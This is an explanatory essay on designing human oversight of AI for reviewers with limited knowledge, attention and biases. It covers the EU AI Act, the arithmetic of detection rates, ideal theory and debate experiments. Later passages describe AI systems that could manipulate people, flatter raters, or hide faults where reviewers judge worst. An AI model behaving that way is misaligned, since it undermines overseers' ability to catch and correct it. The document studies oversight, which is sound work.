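# Designing human oversight of AI for overseers with limited knowledge, limited attention and biases

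## What overseers of AI are asked to do, and the limits they bring to it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Examples include a radiologist checking a scan that software has already marked up, a bank employee rechecking loan applications that a model has turned down, and an engineer approving an AI agent's commands before they run. Anyone assigned this work is an overseer, and an overseer who checks single outputs or actions is a reviewer. Researchers have studied similar jobs for decades in cockpits and nuclear power stations, where people also monitor machines that mostly work. AI worsens an old problem in these jobs, because an organisation often buys a system that does a task better than the staff and then asks the staff to catch its mistakes.

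*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so someone who holds the role but approves everything does not oversee effectively.

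The goals of oversight vary in difficulty. The easiest is a handover, in which a person takes charge once the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the overseer has to notice that a system which seems to be working has produced a bad output. The hardest goal is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the person and system together outperform either alone. Synergy also requires the overseer to leave sound outputs unchanged.

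Writers use the term "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. They would say that a radiologist who corrects the software before anyone treats the patient is exercising control. The meaning of "oversight" in European law is closer to a broader sense that covers both.

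### Three layers, and two positions relative to a decision

Gaube and colleagues consider a hospital that uses AI to look for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags, interpret the images and quickly decide what to do. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary intervention.

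They place at least three layers of oversight around this task. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases, as when a developer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or scanners change, and retrains the model if drift appears. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, but their powers differ. The radiologist can override one result, while a clinical lead can suspend the tool for a whole class of patients and report the fault to the vendor.

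The layers exist partly because some faults are invisible to front-line overseers. In a second case from the same framework, software scores recorded job interviews. Its transcription gets worse when the audio is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English, so those applicants can receive lower scores. A technician who compares scores across groups of applicants is much more likely to notice the problem than a hiring manager, who sees one score at a time and has little reason to suspect the software.

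Overseers also differ in whether they help make a decision or correct it afterwards. In first-degree oversight, the person's involvement could change the initial outcome, as when a doctor weighs a diagnostic suggestion or a judge reads a defendant's risk score before ruling. Second-degree overseers don't influence the initial outcome but audit it, hear an appeal or reverse it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, acted as a second-degree overseer in 2022 when it decided to restore a Facebook post that a partly automated system had removed.

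The distinction is slightly less clear when a decision is fully automated. If a bank's software blocks every card payment above a fraud score, nobody judges the individual payment, and a customer's complaint triggers second-degree oversight at best. But somebody chose the threshold, and that choice shaped every later refusal. For a designer, the two degrees of oversight differ mostly in timing. A first-degree overseer can prevent a harm but often has little time, and the AI's answer is already on the screen. A second-degree overseer has more time and may see more cases, but some of the damage has already happened.

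### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Putting a person in one of these positions is not enough to make them useful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which an overseer has to meet.

Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A broken stop button gives the overseer no causal power, and neither does a right to object if nobody acts on objections.

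Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

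The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. An extreme case is a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. An ordinary conflict of roles can also do damage, for instance when a manager must both fill posts with the strongest-looking candidates and guard against unfair scoring.

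Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who could not have known that an output was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, whatever her employment contract says. Gaube and colleagues warn against such arrangements, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

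The conditions work well as a checklist but less well as a standard, because "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are vague terms. They are deliberately vague, since a toy factory and an intensive care ward need different amounts of each. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given job.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal version of these demands is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers build in or specify the oversight measures, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, put them into practice.

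The article also requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

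Most of this concerns causal power and epistemic access. The Act does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, which is much less demanding than resisting it.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The previous date for these uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, so a tool that reads head scans would ordinarily come under this later date. The European Commission's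 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Limits of knowledge, attention and judgment

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. A cue may never reach the overseer, or she may not notice it, or she may notice it and draw the wrong conclusion. Better data feeds and screens can deal with much of the first problem, but the other two depend heavily on the overseer.

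The most obvious limit is the overseer's knowledge. A homeowner can check that the lights come on after an electrician has rewired the house, but usually cannot tell whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. A reviewer can likewise judge only the surface of an AI-written legal argument or piece of software that is beyond her expertise. Overseers can also lose skill over time, because people who hand a task to a machine practise it less. Gaube and colleagues point to this loss even in safety-critical settings.

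Overseers who know what a fault looks like can still miss one when their attention lapses. A lifeguard trained to recognise a drowning swimmer, for example, may be looking elsewhere after three uneventful hours. People are bad at watching passively for long stretches, and output targets that reward quick acceptance worsen the problem.

Bias here means a consistent tendency to misjudge in the same direction. A driver shows automation bias, or too much trust in an automated system, by following the satellite navigation past a sign saying that the road is closed. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational for overseers to turn to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit, which an earlier study called "learned carelessness". Overseers can therefore become less watchful as the AI improves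 and its faults become rarer. People also make the opposite error, overriding correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

Anchoring draws a person's judgment toward the first number or answer they see. The asking price of a second-hand bicycle, for example, influences the buyer's counter-offer even when the buyer thinks the price absurd. In court, a judge who sees a high risk score beside the case file is more likely to rate the defendant as high risk. According to Sterz and colleagues, this happens partly because the anchor makes people selectively aware of information that agrees with it. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, as when someone who badly wants a particular car reads the good reviews closely and skims the bad ones. An AI system that shows its answer first can trigger both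 biases.

### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

To see how much these limits weaken oversight, a designer needs at least three numbers. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs or actions that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that she rejects. The base rate is the share of all outputs or actions that are faulty.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them (1%) are faulty. A reviewer who detects 60% of the faulty outputs catches 60 and misses 40. If she also wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 sound outputs, she raises 495 false alarms. Only 60 of her 555 rejections are right, or about one in nine.

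Her review cuts the share of faulty outputs from 1% to about 0.4% among those she lets through. Yet she is right on only 9,465 of the 10,000 outputs, while a colleague who accepted everything without looking would have been right on 9,900. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when faults are rare.

The reviewer wrongly rejects 8.25 sound outputs for every fault she catches. Leaving aside her wages, the review is therefore worthwhile only if missing a fault does more than 8.25 times as much harm as rejecting a sound output. That is easily true of a missed brain haemorrhage, but probably not of a clumsy sentence in a marketing email.

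These results depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong (the base rate), which the reviewer cannot influence. The table varies only the base rate and keeps her two rates fixed.

| Base rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | about 500 | 1% |

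In the bottom row, nearly every objection she raises is mistaken. Colleagues may well stop listening to her, and she may stop objecting. She could raise fewer mistaken objections by demanding stronger evidence before she intervenes, but she would then miss more faults. To reduce both kinds of error at once, she needs better information or more skill.

### Random and systematic error

The 40 missed faults in the example could have come from random error or systematic error. Random error varies from case to case and from person to person, so it averages out over many judgments. For example, a tired radiologist might overlook a bleed in the afternoon that she would have seen in the morning, and that her colleague would probably have seen. Systematic error goes in the same direction whenever a certain kind of case comes up. If nobody in the department has learned to recognise a particular type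 of bleed, everyone misses it every time, so averaging their opinions doesn't help.

A second reviewer with the same detection rate would catch about 24 of the 40 faults the first one missed, leaving 16, if the first reviewer's misses were random and the two work independently. If all 40 are of a type that neither can recognise, the second reviewer would catch none of them and still add false alarms.

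Manheim and Homewood similarly say that further review can make up for a reviewer's fallibility but not for her lack of understanding. But biases are a form of fallibility too, and further review may not correct them because people share them. Two reviewers who saw the same high risk score before reading the file may well make the same mistake, however well each understands the case.

These situations can produce the same overall detection rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults may catch six in ten of every kind, or all of a common kind and none of a rarer one. In the second case, neither shorter shifts nor a colleague with the same training will help her catch the rarer faults.

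## Choosing what to assume about the overseers: ideal reasoners or people as they are

A designer usually has to choose the software, staffing and rules before anyone has reviewed a case. Nobody knows at that point whether the reviewers will catch six in ten faults of every kind or miss one kind altogether, so the designer has to assume something about how well they will detect faults.

A designer can assume that overseers reason ideally. They may lack information, but they draw the right conclusions from what they have and act on them. Another option is to assume that they err in ways the designer can describe, such as missing more faults late in a shift or favouring the answer on the screen. The most pessimistic assumption is that overseers will err wherever an error does the most damage, whether through bad luck, through bad faith or because someone has learned how to fool them.

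These assumptions lead to different designs for the hospital that checks head scans for bleeding. A designer who assumes that radiologists are ideal reasoners would show them everything the software produces. A designer who expects automation bias might hide the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. A designer who plans for the worst case would not let a radiologist dismiss a flag alone.

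In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less knowledgeable judge decides. This protocol relies on the ideal-reasoner assumption, because the judge is supposed to recognise the better argument once she hears it, though later versions let her be wrong on a small share of questions. Developers who train a model on human ratings usually assume that raters make the simplest kind of describable error, since the standard statistical model treats their mistakes as random noise. The EU's AI Act names a describable error, automation bias, but relies on overseers to remain aware of it, which comes close to assuming that they are ideal reasoners.

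### Ideal theory and its critics

Political philosophers have argued about a similar choice for decades. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set out what he called ideal theory, which asks what principles would govern a perfectly just society. McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"*, find that his definition assumes that everyone subject to just institutions complies with them and that circumstances favour justice, without obstacles such as extreme poverty.

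Rawls knew that people do not behave like this. He started from the ideal because he thought it was the only way to understand systematically the more pressing problems of actual injustice. According to Walters's *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, Rawls also held that nonideal theory has no aim until someone has identified the ideal, at least in outline.

Philosophers have since used the two terms in so many ways that McPherson and Plunkett propose dropping both. Some call a theory ideal if it assumes full compliance, some if it ignores what is feasible, and others if it describes a final goal for reform. For oversight, the useful distinction is between principles for people who reason and comply as they should and principles for people as they are.

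The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), further distinguished abstraction, which leaves facts out, from idealization, which adds false ones. A staffing plan that refers only to "a radiologist" is an abstraction because it omits her age and eyesight, and its conclusions should hold for any radiologist. A plan that assumes she never tires is an idealization, and its conclusions hold only for people who do not exist. A planner can easily move from abstraction to idealization without noticing. Leaving fatigue out of a description says nothing false, but leaving it out of a calculation of how many scans one person can check in a shift assumes that the person never tires.

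In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), the best-known attack on ideal theory, Charles Mills accepted that all theorists simplify. He objected to simplifications that treat the actual world as a mere deviation from the ideal, not worth studying in its own right. McKenna and Dunne, in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, sort the simplifications he criticizes into four groups: agents, psychology, social institutions and the environment. All four apply to a review desk, where the reviewer's manager may want the queue cleared, her memory is limited, her employer may punish slow work, and everyone around her may believe the tool is almost never wrong.

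Mills argued that theorists who leave such things out lack the concepts to understand what they have omitted, and that their advice can backfire, since acting as if the world were ideal may turn out worse than planning for its faults. He thought the omissions persist because academic philosophers are mostly people whom the omitted facts do not hurt. Walters gives a similar example, in which a committee with no prejudice against disabled people plans a subway and forgets the lifts because its members picture passengers like themselves. Engineers can make the same mistake if they test a review screen when they are rested and already know the system well.

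Robin McKenna extended this critique to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, in his book *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023). McKenna and Dunne argue that advice on gathering evidence or deciding whom to believe can defeat its own purpose if it rests on false assumptions about people's situation. They also report Aidan McGlynn's objection that McKenna is pessimistic about individuals but optimistic about what institutions can do for them. This objection matters for the design of oversight because the committee that checks the reviewers consists of people with much the same limits.

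### The theorem of the second best

Mills's warning that acting on the ideal can make matters worse has a precise counterpart in economics. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that a government unable to meet all the conditions for an efficient economy does not generally do best by meeting as many as it can. If one condition cannot hold, the best available policy usually departs from the others too.

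For example, suppose a factory can sell *q* units at a price of 10 − *q*. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 of harm to the neighbours through smoke that nobody can tax. If the factory is a monopoly, it earns the most by selling 4 units at a price of 6. That price happens to equal the full cost of a unit, including the smoke, and society gains 8 overall. Competition would satisfy one more condition on the economists' list by driving the price down to the production cost of 2. The factories would sell 8 units, and the extra smoke would reduce society's gain to 0.

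The general proof has the same structure. A planner wants to maximise welfare *F*, which depends on the quantities of goods *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, subject to a production limit Φ = 0. At the best point, *F*ᵢ/*F*ₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good *i*, where *F*ᵢ is the welfare gained from a little more of that good and Φᵢ is the resources needed to produce it. If some obstacle holds *F*₁/*F*ₙ at *k* times Φ₁/Φₙ, with *k* ≠ 1, the planner has to treat this as a second constraint. Changing the quantity of any other good can affect the ratios in that constraint, so each of the remaining conditions gains an extra term for this effect. The old conditions remain correct only in special cases where the extra terms cancel out.

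In an ideal review, the reviewer has full information and enough time, weighs the evidence correctly, and is free to reject. If she has only two minutes per case, a forty-page explanation of the AI's reasoning brings her closer to the ideal of full information than a half-page summary would, but it may leave her worse off, because she will spend the two minutes on the introduction.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that a designer can't assume a step towards an ideal will help, and has to check each one. It doesn't show that such steps usually do harm. Information is a good test case because it is guaranteed to be valuable to an ideal reasoner.

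### When free information makes a reviewer worse

The British statistician I. J. Good proved this guarantee in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Imagine someone who has to choose an action and can first look at a piece of evidence at no cost. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, she can still take the action she would have chosen without it, and she will switch only if another action now looks better. Her expected result after looking is therefore at least as good as before. In symbols, with *U*(*a*) for the value of action *a* and *e* for the possible findings:

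Σ P(*e*) · max E[*U*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ max E[*U*(*a*)]

Each maximum is taken over the available actions. The left side is strictly larger if at least one possible finding would change her choice to something better. The proof requires that looking takes no time or money and does not change what is at stake. It also requires her to revise her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the action with the highest expected value.

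Showing the reviewer the AI's answer is not always the best design. Suppose a reviewer decides yes-or-no questions. Half the cases are clear to her, and she gets 95% of those right. On the other half she can only guess, so she gets 50% right. She knows which kind each case is. The AI is right 60% of the time on both halves, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

Working alone, she scores 72.5%, the average of 95% on the clear half and 50% on the unclear half. An ideal reviewer who sees the AI's answer will follow it on the unclear half, where the AI is right 60% of the time and she can only guess. On the clear half she will keep to her own view, because she is right in 38 of every 41 disagreements there. The chance that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Her score rises to 77.5%, the average of 95% and 60%.

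Any reviewer can score 60% by accepting the AI's answer every time, and this accuracy is called the deference baseline. A reviewer who always defers scores 12.5 percentage points lower than she would have without seeing the AI's answer.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 72.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Ideal, sees the AI's answer | 77.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
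| Always defers | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The ideal reviewer accepts the AI's answer on every unclear case, so she catches fewer of its faults than the reviewer who works alone. She makes up for this by almost never rejecting a sound answer. Accepting every unclear case is right only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. If missing a fault did more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound answer, she would reject the AI's answer on every unclear case.

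This is consistent with Good's theorem, which does not apply to the deferring reviewer because she does not weigh the AI's answer against what she already knows. The theorem therefore does not justify the design. Real reviewers fall somewhere between her and an ideal reasoner. Where they fall may depend on when they see the AI's answer, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

A better AI would make the problem harder to see. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the reviewer who defers to it would beat the unaided one by 17.5 points and still catch none of its mistakes.

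### What an ideal is still good for

The example also supports the other side of the dispute. To say that the deferring reviewer does badly, we need some idea of how a good reasoner would use the same information. Automation bias means too much trust in a machine, and "too much" implies a right amount. If a hospital compared its radiologists only with one another, it would never notice a mistake they all make.

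The philosopher Mona Simion makes a related point against McKenna. In McKenna and Dunne's summary, she wants epistemologists to study how people ought to form beliefs and to leave the study of how they actually do so to psychologists and sociologists. She still draws on those fields, because what people ought to do depends on what they can do, which psychologists help to find out.

David Estlund, the most thorough defender of demanding ideals, argues in *Utopophobia* that a standard of justice can be correct and worth understanding even if no society will ever meet it. Estlund (2021) points out that people may be able to do things they will never do. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, for instance, but he won't. Opponents of demanding ideals commonly miss this distinction when they argue that a principle must be false because a society will never live up to it and nobody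 has a duty to do the impossible.

A manager would make the same mistake by concluding that a duty to read the audit log is unreasonable because nobody in the department reads it. It would be different if the duty were to check a mathematical proof that a reviewer could not follow however hard she tried. But Estlund is defending standards, which he says need not be useful as practical guides. A designer can agree that reviewers ought to read the log and still refuse to build a system that is safe only if they do.

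Walters argues that nonideal theorists exclude utopian thinking by their choice of method, and so risk entrenching an unjust status quo. Designing oversight for reviewers as they are carries a similar risk, because their behavior is partly a product of their quotas, software and training. If a designer observes that reviewers spend twenty seconds on each case and builds a screen to suit, the design may make permanent a pace that management could easily have changed.

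Walters would have theorists move between the two approaches without any rule for when to switch. This is sensible advice for philosophers but doesn't much help someone with a deadline. Elizabeth Anderson's view, which McPherson and Plunkett describe, is easier to apply. She treats ideals as proposed solutions to known problems, to be tested by experience like hypotheses. One such ideal is that a reviewer with ten minutes per case will catch most faults, which a hospital could start testing within weeks.

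### Rules for knaves

So far, we have assumed that the overseers are honest. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is "a knave", a person who acts only from private interest. He thought this assumption was false but recommended it because people behave worse in groups, where their own party's approval protects them from shame, and because a self-interested majority is enough to control an assembly.

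James Madison made the idea more constructive in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. Since neither citizens nor their rulers are angels, he wrote, each branch of government needs both the power and a personal motive to resist the others. An official who guards his own office then also protects the public. But *Federalist* No. 55, usually attributed to him, adds that republican government depends on good qualities in people more than any other form does.

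In oversight, a knave is someone who lacks the right intentions, such as a reviewer who approves everything to go home early, or one who takes a vendor's money. Second signatures and surprise audits protect against such people, and some organisations build such distrust into their ordinary procedures. A designer can also extend Hume's maxim from motives to judgment by planning as if an enemy had chosen the cases that an honest reviewer gets wrong.

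The economist Bruno Frey objected to the maxim in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He argued that people often follow rules because they think it right, and that rules that treat them as likely cheats weaken that motive. Part of his evidence came from Switzerland, where tax evasion was lower in cantons that gave citizens a more direct say in politics. But cantons differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

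Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a more direct sign of crowding out in a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste store. About 51% of the residents they surveyed said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, acceptance fell to about 25%. The survey shows that an added incentive can reduce support for a public good, though the incentive was money rather than surveillance, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

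In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), the British social policy scholar Julian Le Grand considers how to design public services when staff may be knaves, who act out of self-interest, or knights, who want to serve others. Knaves can exploit a service designed for knights, but a service designed for knaves can turn knights into knaves. Le Grand therefore looks for incentives that work on both. In AI oversight, prompt feedback on missed faults might do this, since a conscientious reviewer wants to know what she missed and a lazy one learns that somebody is checking. Filming reviewers at their desks probably wouldn't, because it could make the conscientious ones care less about the work.

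### The dispute in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people want, face the same choice whenever they train a system on human judgments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) first consider defining the right answer to a question as the one a person would give if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding her biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. But they doubt that the definition is so simple for actual people, and cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing a person's errors one at a time may never lead to a definite set of values.

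Irving and Askell conclude that researchers have to run experiments on people, using debate as their example. They expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. If she drops a bias once a debater points it out, she will reach better verdicts than she would alone. If she likes to hear her bias confirmed, the debater who confirms it will win, and training will produce more flattery. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, though they admit this is only an intuition. The threshold could vary from question to question, and nobody knew which side of it ordinary people fall on.

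AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well. Each experiment should test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. The debaters need practice, because a judge who sees through clumsy liars may still believe skilled ones. In an early prototype, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But a judge could also identify the honest player by making both list details quickly, which is hard for human liars but might not be for an AI system.

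A trial with experts in theoretical computer science went worse. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. An analysis that assumed an ideal judge would probably have missed this problem. In a second trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

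Drawing on research on forecasting, Irving and Askell also hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges". The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals did, and brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell treat overseers' errors as something researchers can describe and partly fix, but leave open whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another.

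The computer engineer Wei Dai had already been more pessimistic in two posts from December 2018, listed on the *Human-AI Safety* page of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations. Even an AI system that tried to help could push them outside that range, for example by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could develop, or by producing a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument.

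Dai's other worry was deliberate manipulation. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target now believes or does what he wanted, but a defender has no such measure because it is hard to say what separates manipulation from useful discussion. If Dai is right, it is much easier to train AI systems to manipulate people than to train them to defend people against manipulation.

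Dai suggested an AI system whose final goal refers to what idealized humans would want after reflecting in a safe and supportive setting. The system would learn from actual people only as a means to that goal, so it could stop relying on them if they became corrupted. One researcher objected that people in a real situation may understand it better than idealized people who consider it from a distance, citing the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding until he underwent it himself. Another participant replied that idealized people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, including waterboarding, once they were ready for it. The researcher accepted this and withdrew the objection.

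The reply works as a defence of the ideal, but it doesn't address the weaknesses of the actual staff. No company can consult idealized people, and any system that tries to work out what they would say has to start from the judgments of actual people. The researcher who raised the objection hoped instead to train supervisors of AI systems to overcome these weaknesses. Dai doubted that training could reliably prevent corruption in people with so much power.

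Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, claims that the field has already adopted a non-ideal approach. Developers who train language models on human feedback collect judgments about which of several answers is better, train the model towards the preferred ones and patch the worst harms as they appear, without starting from a theory of the perfectly just machine. Pattison takes the success of this method as evidence that alignment does not need an ideal to aim at. He allows that ideals may matter more for long-term planning, for positive duties (as opposed to the avoidance of harm) and for alignment across cultures.

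He describes the method accurately, but he defines the terms by whether someone specifies an ideal first, and explicitly sets aside false simplifying assumptions. Developers can be nonideal about the goal and still idealize the raters in O'Neill's sense. The usual statistical model does this by treating a rater's choice as her true preference plus random noise. But raters also share systematic errors, such as a liking for confident or flattering answers, and the model will learn those. Pattison's evidence of success is open to the same doubt, because ratings can rise when answers get better or when they merely please the raters more. Determining which has happened requires a standard that doesn't come from the ratings.

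### Comparing designs when their assumptions are false

A designer who cannot tell which assumption is true can compare how badly each design would do if its assumption were false. The example of the reviewer who was 95% right on the clear half of cases provides numbers for this comparison. The designer could show her the AI's answer, withhold it and let her decide alone, or accept the AI's answer without her review. For the worst case, suppose some reviewers are saboteurs who want the wrong answer to be accepted.

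| Design | Ideal reviewer | Reviewer who defers to any answer shown | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the AI's answer | 77.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Withhold the AI's answer | 72.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| No reviewer | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Showing the answer gains 5 points if the reviewer is ideal and loses 12.5 if she defers. Showing it is therefore better on average only if more than about 71% of reviewers use the answer ideally, assuming the rest defer. A designer without evidence for a share that high should withhold the answer, since that design does equally well with both kinds of reviewer.

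The saboteur does more damage when she can see the AI's answer, because on unclear cases she can then choose the opposite of an answer that is usually right. Good's theorem holds for bad aims as well as good ones. A designer who planned only for her would be safest with no reviewer at all. But even if every other reviewer is honest and works alone, saboteurs would have to make up more than about 28% of the staff before removing reviewers became the better choice. Few organisations have nearly that many, so a full set of rules designed for knaves would do most of them more harm than good, even without counting any loss of goodwill among the honest staff.

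Assuming the worst is much more plausible for the AI's errors than for the reviewer's motives. The table assumes that the AI is equally reliable on clear and unclear cases. But training on human approval rewards outputs whose faults reviewers miss, so the remaining faults may be concentrated in the cases reviewers judge least well. Suppose the AI is still right 60% of the time overall, but is always right on the clear half and only 20% right on the unclear half. A reviewer who reasons perfectly but still believes the old figures will follow it on every unclear case, and her score will fall from 77.5% to 57.5%. If the designer withheld the AI's answer, she would still score 72.5%.

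## Measuring how often reviewers miss AI errors

Those comparisons use invented figures. To choose between designs for real reviewers, a designer has to know how many of the AI's errors they miss and how many correct answers they reject. Published experiments give a rough first estimate, but most don't report a detection rate and hardly any follow people through an ordinary working month, so the designer will also have to test the organisation's own staff.

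### The average over 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare tests with different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

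People with AI help did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People working with an AI did better than either did alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies shows both outcomes, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so in every 100 cases they got at least four wrong that the AI had got right. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points above the AI's own score, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases, a detection rate of at least 63%.

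Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review helps least when an AI system does the job better than the organisation's staff.

The average is a poor guide to how any particular review team will perform. Nearly 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and much of it remains unexplained. The search ended in June 2023, so the experiments also cover few of the chat assistants and agents that people now review.

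*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Human Development re-analysis of the same 74 papers, attributes the poor average result to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since people who never find out whether their overrides were right are unlikely to get better at overriding.

### Teachers, recruiters and bankers

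*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals notice a plain mistake in their own field, which an average over mixed tasks doesn't show. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The pupil deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

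The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the proposed grade was too generous, the averages were 1.94 for a colleague and 1.82 for the AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

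Teachers corrected grades that were too harsh more fully than grades that were too generous, whether the grade was labelled as an AI's or a human colleague's. They closed about half of the three-point gap for the harsh grades and little more than a third of it for the generous ones. The AI label made a difference only for the harsh grades, and even there most of the uncorrected error would have remained with a colleague's grade, so this looks like ordinary anchoring.

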